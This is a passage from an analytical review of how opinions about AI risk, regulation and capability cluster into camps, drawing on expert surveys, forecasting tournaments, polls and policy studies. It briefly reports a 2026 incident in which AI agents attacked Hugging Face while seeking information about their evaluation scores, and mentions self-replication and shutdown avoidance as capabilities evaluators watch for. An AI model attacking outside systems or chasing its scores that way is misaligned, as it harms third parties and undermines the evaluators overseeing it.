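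*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the 2022 research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. It examines the future each text describes, its view of society, the role it gives science, and how much choice it leaves people. The paper finds that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which is a worldwide off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community resistance for DAIR. The resemblance is useful, although manifestos on any subject tend to present the future this way.

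Choosing one text per camp hides any disagreement within that camp. MIRI's text also has to represent Amodei's views, and DAIR's text is mainly about how to conduct research rather than which laws to pass. The four points of comparison are also not four dimensions in the statistical sense, because three texts could differ on all four and still be plotted in two dimensions.

Bristow and colleagues divide the debate most finely. They list nine disagreements, including whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether open models pose a significant risk. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers, and Bristow and colleagues rightly argue that many people's combinations fit neither the ethics nor the safety stereotype. But nine questions don't necessarily require nine dimensions, because one would be enough if all the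 answers were perfectly correlated. Bristow and colleagues accept that some answers may correlate with the divide between ethics and safety, but they don't measure how strongly.

Bristow and colleagues have a practical reason to stress the variety of views. When people sort neatly into camps, few "surprising validators" remain, meaning people who publicly say the other side is right about something. They worry that losing such people would make the debate more hostile and regulation harder to pass.

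A more recent paper, *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), sorts views by only two questions: how far and fast AI will progress, and whether people can control it. Those who expect limited progress hold what the paper calls the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many tasks but leaves the economy and the system of states recognisable. Those who expect superintelligence hold the dominance doctrine if they think its makers can control it, since the first country to build it could then overpower the rest. If they think nobody can control it, they hold the extinction doctrine.

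The map explains the arms race better than the division into three camps does, but it leaves out what people want governments to do. LeCun, Andreessen and the AI critic Gary Marcus all fall under the replacement doctrine, although Marcus wants far stricter regulation than the other two. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines. Two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and their map is most detailed in the areas most useful to that campaign.

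### What the dimensions might be

Most of the ethics camp disagrees with MIRI and Andreessen about how capable AI will become. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* traces this dispute to theories of knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch thinks knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and criticise them, and that a language model can only fill in gaps between things people have already written. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against his view. Amodei treats thinking as information processing, so more computers can supply more of it.

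MIRI and Andreessen disagree mainly on a separate question, whether people can control very capable AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky to root disagreements that include whether the argument that AI threatens human extinction is testable and whether it is internally consistent. These are questions of fact and logic, so the two men could in principle change their minds without changing their values.

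An important question is whether good values come with ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute replies that this is a poor guide to language models, because a model must represent what people praise and condemn in order to predict the text they write. Later training therefore selects from something already full of human values. This does differ from the older picture of a machine that starts with no values, but a model could represent human values without holding them, just as a con artist can understand what a victim cares about without caring about it too.

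Capability and control are easy to confuse because both go into a single estimate of risk. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of threats in which users set their own probability for each path. Suppose one user thinks superhuman AI is 90% likely and would have a 10% chance of escaping control, while another thinks it is 10% likely and would have a 90% chance of escaping. Both put the risk at 9%. The first has good reason to improve control methods now, while the second might reasonably prefer a treaty that takes effect only if superhuman AI starts to look close.

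Views on who can be trusted with power are harder to put on a scale, because people distrust different groups. Andreessen fears regulators, the ethics camp fears companies, and Amodei fears authoritarian governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same pattern in the texts they study, where MIRI would put international authorities in charge, Andreessen would choose entrepreneurs, and DAIR would choose marginalised communities. A single scale from "worried about power" to "relaxed about power" would again put Gebru and Kitchen together.

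The question of who holds power is also separate from the question of whether AI can be controlled. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that much safety research tries to make AI obey, which would give the people in charge a better weapon. Another answers that researchers want AI to serve human values, not a president or a clique. But the researchers' intentions may not determine who gets to use their methods. Perfect obedience would remove MIRI's main worry and make the ethics camp's worse, so someone could switch from the first worry to the second and be no less worried overall.

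The last candidate dimension is the weight people give to the future. *PRISM* (2025) notes that accelerationists and doomers both think about distant outcomes, while advocates of near-term action put existing social harms first. This separates the ethics camp from the other two, but it explains less than it seems to, because a 10% risk of extinction is alarming even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

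Bristow and colleagues suggest a better way to describe the difference in values, associating the safety camp with helping the greatest number of people, including future ones, and the ethics camp with giving extra weight to those who are worst off. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, whereas a biased hiring tool mostly hurts people who already face discrimination. A person who cares most about equality may therefore prioritize fixing the hiring tool even if they also care about the future. Bristow and colleagues also note that "near-term" is a poor name for bias, which will be around for a long time.

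Three of the four candidate dimensions (capability, control and whom to trust with power) each explain disputes that the others don't. The fourth, how much weight to give the future, adds the least to the explanation, at least among people who think the risk is large.

### People between the camps

Several prominent people are easier to place on these dimensions than in a camp.

| | Will AI surpass people soon? | Can people control it? | Whose power is the main worry? |
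|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | It may | Not with current methods | Small groups that control AI, and AI itself |
| Amodei | Yes, within a few years | Yes, with enough care | Authoritarian states |
| LeCun | Not by enlarging language models | Yes, through good design | A few companies with closed models |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Abilities will grow, but society will change over decades | Yes, by limiting what AI can do | Companies and states that concentrate power |

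Bengio takes the safety camp's position on regulation, extinction and AGI. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he was still warning of "huge dangers" in November 2026. He differs from MIRI in how much he worries about the people who control AI. Amadori and colleagues cite him on the danger that whoever controls a superintelligence could escape democratic checks. He also proposes milder remedies than a ban. According to the Cosmos Institute, he wants governments to be ready to license advanced AI and order pauses, and companies to devote a third of their research budgets to safety.

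Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%. That estimate would alarm most accelerationists, yet he builds the technology. His belief that care can make the risk very small explains this better than any disagreement about how capable AI will be. Amadori and colleagues classify people by what they expect to happen, but Amodei describes what could happen under good and bad choices, which is partly why they have to cite him under three doctrines.

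LeCun shares the accelerationists' opposition to regulating AI research and the ethics camp's doubts about language models. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed test environments. He added that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", although nobody had asked them to attack another company.

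LeCun now makes an exception to his doubts about capability. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports from Seoul that he described current AI as reproducing accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software. He still expects gradual progress, and thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Someone who accepted his view of control but rejected his forecast would be closer to Andreessen.

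Narayanan and Kapoor would share the replacement doctrine with Andreessen because they expect AI to leave society's basic structure intact. Their views on power are much closer to AI Now's. Unusually, they think AI's abilities can keep growing without its power growing to match. A single axis for "AI optimism" would put them near the middle and make them look like undecided moderates, although their position is firm and detailed.

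### Tight packages in a wide space

The number of dimensions needed to describe people's views doesn't determine how tightly those views are packaged. Views can differ along many dimensions and still cluster around a few combinations of positions.

Suppose the three camps are equal in size, and every member gives the camp's usual answers about regulation, extinction and AGI. Only three of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers occur, so the packages are as tight as they can be. Yet the correlation between answers to any two questions is only 0.5 in absolute value. If a person scores 1 on a question when their camp stands alone on it and 0 otherwise, each question has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. Nobody scores 1 on two questions, so the covariance is 0 − 1/9, and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −0.5.

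With three camps, principal component analysis would find two components that each explain half the variance. With only two camps that disagreed on every question, every correlation would be 1 or −1, and a single component would explain all the variance. People's answers are perfectly predictable in both cases, but with three camps an observer may need two answers to predict the rest. Someone who opposes regulation must be an accelerationist, but someone who supports it could belong to either of the other camps, and their answer to a question about extinction would show which.

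A modest average correlation can arise because beliefs are only loosely linked, or because the camps hold tightly linked beliefs but differ on more than one dimension. Researchers can tell these apart by counting how often people hold combinations of beliefs that tight packages would exclude. LeCun holds one such combination, since he opposes regulating research and doubts that AGI is near.

The Cosmos Institute thinks that people's opinions cluster across five disagreements: machine consciousness, early regulation, whether ability brings good values, whether language models can discover new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers. It argues that people could hold any combination of views, but that those who share a temperament, such as a taste for formal arguments or a habit of treating uncertainty as a reason to act, tend to give similar answers. This is plausible, but the institute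 offers no measurements. In Field's survey, experts' views on whether AIs might deserve moral concern had little to do with their other answers, which is a reason for caution about at least the first disagreement.

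## What studies of experts and organisations show

Field's survey comes closest to measuring packages among people who work on AI, because the same respondents answered a set of questions. Field used the language model Claude to collect objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the most common ones into nine statements for respondents to agree or disagree with. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

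### Two clusters among machine-learning experts

The answers fell into two clusters. The first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", is the view that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

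Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. This is a low threshold, because at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, and in a sample of 111 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.42. Field's diagram also leaves out the statements with the weakest correlations, which makes the beliefs look more tightly connected than they would if it showed all nine statements.

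The averages below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
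| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers stand out in most rows, but they made up only 9.3% of the sample. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so the column is probably based on seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

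Even a group that small can make beliefs look linked. Safety researchers scored about 1.7 points below everyone else on whether risks are overstated, and about 1.6 points below on the off switch. If 9% of a sample differs from the rest by those amounts, the two answers will correlate at about 0.14 even if they are unrelated within each group. (The calculation is 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.7 × 1.6, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, 1.19 and 1.32.) A difference between professions could therefore account for more than half of a correlation at the 0.25 threshold.

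Many respondents also mixed the two views. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements, one from each cluster. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still worth studying, but few people would hold both beliefs if each cluster were a tight package.

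Moral concern for AIs did not belong to either cluster. Field reports that 57% agreed that some AIs might deserve it and that support was similar across groups, but safety researchers scored one point higher on average than academics. Seven people are too few to show whether the belief belongs to the safety package.

The survey's "timelines" question measures when respondents want AGI, not when they expect it, so it provides little evidence about their forecasts. Two of the nine statements are closer to forecasts, and on both the safety researchers seemed more confident that AGI was within reach.

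Field also didn't ask about open weights, competition with China, present harms or legislation, but some respondents raised these subjects in their free-text answers. One thought unethical corporations were a more pressing risk than an evil AI, which is close to the AI ethics camp's view. Another complained that America was imposing restrictions while enemy nations overtook it, as someone on the Tech Right might. In their responses to the nine statements, both could register only as sceptics about catastrophe.

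Field suspects that much of this scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story, and opinions barely changed. A short passage is a weak treatment, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. The experiment also couldn't test constraint in Converse's dynamic sense, which is whether changing one belief changes others, because no belief changed enough.

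### What the experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, examines the reasons people give for their views, which a correlation can't show. It draws on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, whose long interviews with scientists, executives and others often cover AI.

The researchers had language models break each guest's argument into premises of five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, including arguments by guests who had never met, and identified the premises that clashed. The researchers call clashes that were not just consequences of other clashes "root" divergences.

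The researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones from different speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The researchers then measured what share of the root divergences involved each kind of premise, and compared it with the share expected if people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned.

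| Kind of premise | Share of root divergences | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction.

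Value judgements made up 33.4% of the divergences about chatbot companions, compared with 25.6% expected, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes chatbot companions, said they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but preferred human contact for its own sake.

The result on extinction is good evidence that LeCun's and Yampolskiy's camps don't disagree mainly about values. It may not extend to the ethics camp, because the detailed comparisons covered extinction, jobs and human relationships but not discrimination or surveillance, where differences over how much priority to give the worst-off could matter more. People who want machines to replace humanity would also disagree that extinction is unacceptable.

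One weakness of the method is that the models had to infer 42.5% of guests' value premises, because the guests left them unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but their review didn't cover the later comparisons between speakers. *Why They Disagree* also analyses each topic separately, so it can't show whether views come in packages, such as whether guests who fear extinction also fear unemployment.

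### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had earlier brought opponents together for a project described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, eleven "concerned" experts and eleven "sceptics" spent eight weeks in online discussions and video calls, trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were experts on the subject.

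At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours participating, and the concerned group spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

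Sceptics and concerned experts both thought powerful AI was likely, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

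The safety package usually combines the belief that AI will surpass people this century with the belief that it would probably kill them, but holding the first belief did not commit anyone to the second. Sceptics and the concerned group disagreed partly because of broader habits of thought. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the record of intelligent species driving others extinct.

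The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to such a demonstration than anything available to them in 2023, although the agents were looking for information about their scores, not trying to avoid shutdown.

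The project can't show how common either view is. The organisers recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so two distant groups were certain to appear. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in effective altruism suggested which concerned experts to recruit. The two groups also differed in profession. Specialists may worry more because they know more, or because people who are already worried choose the field.

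The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so past accuracy does not settle which group to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which tracks the beliefs of computer scientists, economists and technologists alongside those of superforecasters and the public. By the eighth round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on AGI. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would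 agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

The definition was demanding. The AI had to outperform the top tenth of professionals at most tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts were also made before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Even so, superforecasters no longer look like sceptics about AI's abilities. Those who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their rating of AI's likely impact by about twice as much as the experts did.

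Almost 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier, and this pairing of earlier dates with more optimism fits the accelerationist package better than the safety package. But these comparisons are between whole groups. To find packages, a study would have to check whether the individuals who expect AGI soonest are also the most hopeful, and the panel's monthly questions would suit that well.

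### When officials follow their party

Local politicians in the United States can draw on their party's existing package of views. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023, after it.

Democrats and Republicans expected much the same things from AI. Their answers differed reliably on only two of 17 questions about its effects between 2025 and 2050, those on physical health and quality of life. But they differed on 13 of 15 policy proposals and on whether the government should regulate AI at all.

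The sizes of the gaps between the parties suggest that officials carried their existing positions on welfare and taxes over to AI policy. On a five-point scale, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, Democrats scored about 1.7 points higher than Republicans on universal basic income and 1.3 points higher on corporate taxes. The gap was 0.6 points on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The parties had been arguing about welfare and taxes long before anyone proposed them as responses to AI.

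| Share who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16, although Hatz and colleagues could not rule out chance. Officials' support for regulation in general rose, but their support for specific policies hardly changed. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The two waves sampled different people, so the survey cannot show whether the officials who grew more pessimistic were the ones who came to support regulation.

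The 1,028 officials surveyed were politicians, not AI specialists. Over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to face any soon. The survey had no questions about extinction, AGI dates or open weights. To keep the questionnaire short, each official saw only five of the 15 policies, chosen at random. The chance that an official saw any given pair was (5/15) × (4/14), or 9.5%, so only about 98 officials would have answered both questions. The survey is therefore a poor source for measuring constraint between AI policies, but a good one for measuring the effect of party.

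### Ten thousand letters to the White House

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort them into six worldviews: accelerationists, safety advocates, public interest AI, responsible AI advocates, open AI innovators, and national security hawks. Gemini assigned most comments two worldviews. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo chose the same worldviews about 85% of the time.

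All three camps are recognisable among the six, with "public interest AI" standing in for the ethics camp. They were almost certain to appear, because the researchers took the list from their own earlier work and told the model to use it. The researchers also specified which views belonged together. They listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase and told the model to attribute comments about American leadership in a global race to hawks. Sorting comments by those rules can't show whether people who want to beat China also tend to oppose regulation.

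Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and found that industry and civil society disagreed about preemption. Technology companies and venture capitalists wanted one federal rule, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. The companies also disagreed with each other about open weights. Meta opposed export controls on open models, Anthropic wanted restrictions on some models' weights, and OpenAI called the choice between open and closed a false one.

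Several companies fit more than one category. Anthropic appears as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk. Meta is an accelerationist and an open innovator, and also makes the hawks' argument that open models extend American influence. Intel appears under responsibility, openness and safety. The researchers attribute much of this variety to companies' different business models and strategies. Hardly any of the companies mentioned discrimination or equity, the subjects that mattered most to civil rights groups.

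The civil society category is too broad to identify a camp. It holds 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept, including comments from private individuals, universities, trade associations, JPMorgan and PepsiCo. The model discarded 485 comments as vague or unserious, including one that dismissed AI as a scam. Another 463 received only one label. Many of those condemned AI companies for using artists' work without permission, and few saw any benefit in AI. Leaving out people who gave a blunt opinion but no policy makes the remaining comments look more like coherent worldviews.

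The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract individual recommendations from the same comments and put them in a searchable database. Counting which recommendations appear together would be a better way to look for packages, because nobody would have to decide in advance what the camps are.

### Coalitions in Washington

In *Game changer*, Wang (2024) combined close reading of 2023 congressional testimony and AI manifestos with semantic network analysis, which maps the words and ideas that speakers use together. Wang found sharp divisions among several "pro-tech" groups, which stressed innovation and economic benefits, and "pro-rights" groups, which stressed human rights and safety. Arguments typical of the safety and ethics camps were therefore on the same side.

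Looking for divisions can hide what opponents have in common. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) instead used Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 to study how shared understandings of AI, including mistaken ones, affected early attempts to govern it.

Political scientists have a standard method for studying such alliances, the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed from the late 1980s. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and others who both share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their efforts, often for a decade or more.

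The framework arranges beliefs in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets or the state. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, for example in judging how serious AI's dangers are and whether they justify restricting companies. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the amount of computing power above which a law should cover a model. People change secondary beliefs fairly easily, often to protect their policy core, and hardly ever change the deep core. The framework therefore predicts that allies will agree closely on the main policy questions and bargain over the details.

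Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the framework to AI policy under President Biden and found two coalitions. The libertarian "innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. They credit the first coalition with keeping American regulation limited.

Accelerationists would fit well among the innovation regulationists. It is doubtful, by the framework's standard, that the safety and ethics camps formed a single coalition against them. Both wanted binding rules, but the safety camp considered extinction the most serious problem while the ethics camp considered it a distraction, and the seriousness of a problem is part of the policy core. Their joint opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws looks more like an alliance over one bill.

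### Why the counts differ

| Study | Groups | Do the three camps reappear? |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Two clusters of belief | The safety camp and its sceptics do; no statement could identify the ethics camp |
| *Why They Disagree* | Two sides on each topic, set by the method | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two, chosen in advance | The safety camp does; the sceptics were not chosen as accelerationists |
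| Hatz and colleagues | Two main parties | No |
| Carvão and colleagues | Six, fixed in advance | Yes, with three other groups |
| Wang | Several, on two broad sides | Partly; safety and rights are on one side |
| Müller-Perron | Two coalitions | Partly; supporters of stricter rules are together |

The number of groups researchers find depends heavily on what they ask. A critic of corporate power and a venture capitalist can give similar answers about catastrophe, since both may doubt the risk, and the safety and ethics camps can give similar answers about regulation, since both may favour it. To tell all three camps apart, researchers need to ask the same people about both topics and group them by their answers.

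None of these studies does that across the six issues. Field's comes closest, but almost all its questions are about the argument over catastrophe. There is still no figure for AI professionals comparable to the average correlation of about 0.34 that Converse's data gave for congressional candidates in 1958.

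## How loosely the public's views on AI hang together

Pollsters survey the public about AI much more often than researchers survey experts, but they usually publish the share of people who gave each answer, not how well one answer predicts another. Even so, the percentages show that many people combine views that rarely go together in the three camps.

### Worried, hopeful and in favour of rules

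In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten said protecting workers and about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), so at least about 60% must have wanted both.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought the same of competing with China. At least 30% must have thought both human control and innovation were highly important.

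People can rate every goal as important when a poll doesn't make them choose between goals. A Politico poll that month did ask about a trade-off. It found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Someone at MIRI who saw that possibility would readily choose to slow down.

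Many people who like AI also disagree with the accelerationists about regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less. Support for more regulation was strong even among the people who use AI most and those who like it most.

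None of this shows how loosely the answers are connected. If 80% of people want human control and 50% want innovation, the correlation between the two could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. It would be −0.5 if only 30% of people wanted both, which is the smallest possible overlap, and 0.5 if everyone who wanted innovation also wanted human control.

People may also worry about extinction without thinking about it much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But in its own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children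 were the strongest.

Trippenbach and his co-authors want to mobilise the public, so they looked for messages that move people rather than measuring beliefs. Still, someone who seldom thinks about AI has few chances to notice that two of their opinions about it conflict. AI has become a bigger political issue since 2025, which may have given people more chances to notice.

### When one answer predicts another

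Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, correlated the answers that 1,099 American adults gave in mid-2023 and found two clusters of attitudes.

One cluster was about risk. People who thought AI might cause extinction also tended to see it as a threat to themselves and their country, and to support bans on technologies such as sentient AI. The other was about morality and included trust in AI, positive feelings towards it, concern for how people treat it, and a belief that language models have something like a mind. People who scored high on one cluster tended to score low on the other. But in Field's survey of experts, moral concern for AIs was largely unrelated to fear of catastrophe.

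The clusters resemble packages, but they are narrow. Expecting AI to harm future generations and expecting it to cause extinction are nearly the same opinion, so a correlation between them is less surprising than one between views on extinction and views on export controls would be. The survey did not cover China or open weights.

Some of the correlations were also too weak for the views to form a package. People who thought reality matched science fiction saw slightly more risk in AI and also trusted it more, even though people who saw more risk tended to trust AI less. Strong correlations can't produce this pattern, because if the science-fiction belief had correlated with both risk and trust at more than about 0.71, risk and trust would have had to correlate positively.

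Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a more elaborate method on a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others. Arrows lead to each answer from its "parents", the answers that predict it directly. The probability of any full set of answers is then

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

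Two answers with no arrow between them can still be correlated, but only through other answers. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions to age, so the arrows' directions partly reflect their assumptions.

In the network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to opinions about the European Union's planned AI law, and those opinions lead to support for legal requirements on AI. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. By the study's main measure, the fear explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions about the law, which would mean the two views are very closely connected.

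That figure seems to describe variation in the model's predictions, not variation between people. The published probabilities imply that the fear accounts for only about 9% of the differences between people in whether they considered the law too weak (a correlation of 0.3). Opinions about the law account for about 4.5% of the differences in support for legal requirements (a correlation of 0.21).

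Across the whole chain, fear of losing control barely predicts support for legal requirements. The network's probabilities imply that about 91% of the people most afraid of losing control would support such requirements, compared with about 88% of the least afraid. The difference is small mainly because 90% of all respondents supported the requirements, which left little disagreement to predict.

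Cremaschi and colleagues also drew separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, and included those who answered "both" in each. The reasons people gave for their view, such as job losses or better health care, were densely linked in both networks. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that worried people have more connected beliefs, although the researchers describe the beliefs of the risk-minded as "politically activated and thematically entangled".

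The difference is clearer by political leaning. Voting intention was directly linked to support for regulation only in the risk network, where 95% of left-leaning respondents and 87% of right-leaning ones supported it. An eight-point gap is little basis for an ideology when both groups overwhelmingly support regulation.

### Religion, family and trust predict little

Opinions about AI might still belong to ideological packages much older than AI. Someone's views on religion, authority and immigration could shape their reaction to a new technology, even if they have never heard of open weights. Flanders and Nungsari tested this with World Values Survey interviews that began in 2024 and 2025. They sorted all 40,960 respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using the question about AI. Then they checked what share of each profile thought AI was good for humanity.

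The favourable share ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles. A person's profile accounted for 0.70% of the variance in answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. Overall, 57.4% of people with an opinion were favourable, so guessing "favourable" for all of them would be right that often. Knowing each person's profile would improve that by less than 0.2 percentage points, because only one profile had an unfavourable majority.

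The profiles did not rank in order from traditional to modern either. Secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions were the most favourable, followed closely by three religious profiles at 60% to 61%. The most cosmopolitan secular liberals were at 54.1%, and religious social traditionalists were the least favourable.

Grouping people into profiles discards detail, and values predicted views of AI better when Flanders and Nungsari used the survey answers individually. They trained a statistical model on 287 items from the survey. Given one person who was favourable to AI and one who was not, the model correctly identified the favourable one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best predictor was whether a person thought science and technology made the world better, which is closer to a general liking for technology than to a worldview.

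When the researchers trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, its average success rate fell to 65%. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it did little better than chance. The link between values and views on AI in one country may not hold in another. About one respondent in eight had never heard of AI.

The study included only one question about AI, though, so it can't rule out that opinions on AI itself form tight packages. Even if everyone who thought AI was good for humanity also opposed regulation, expected AGI soon and wanted open weights, and everyone else took the opposite positions, the figure would still be 0.70%.

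### The same questions for elites and the public

To find out whether elites have tighter packages of views than the public, researchers need to ask both groups the same questions. At least three studies of views on AI have done so, though each defines elites differently.

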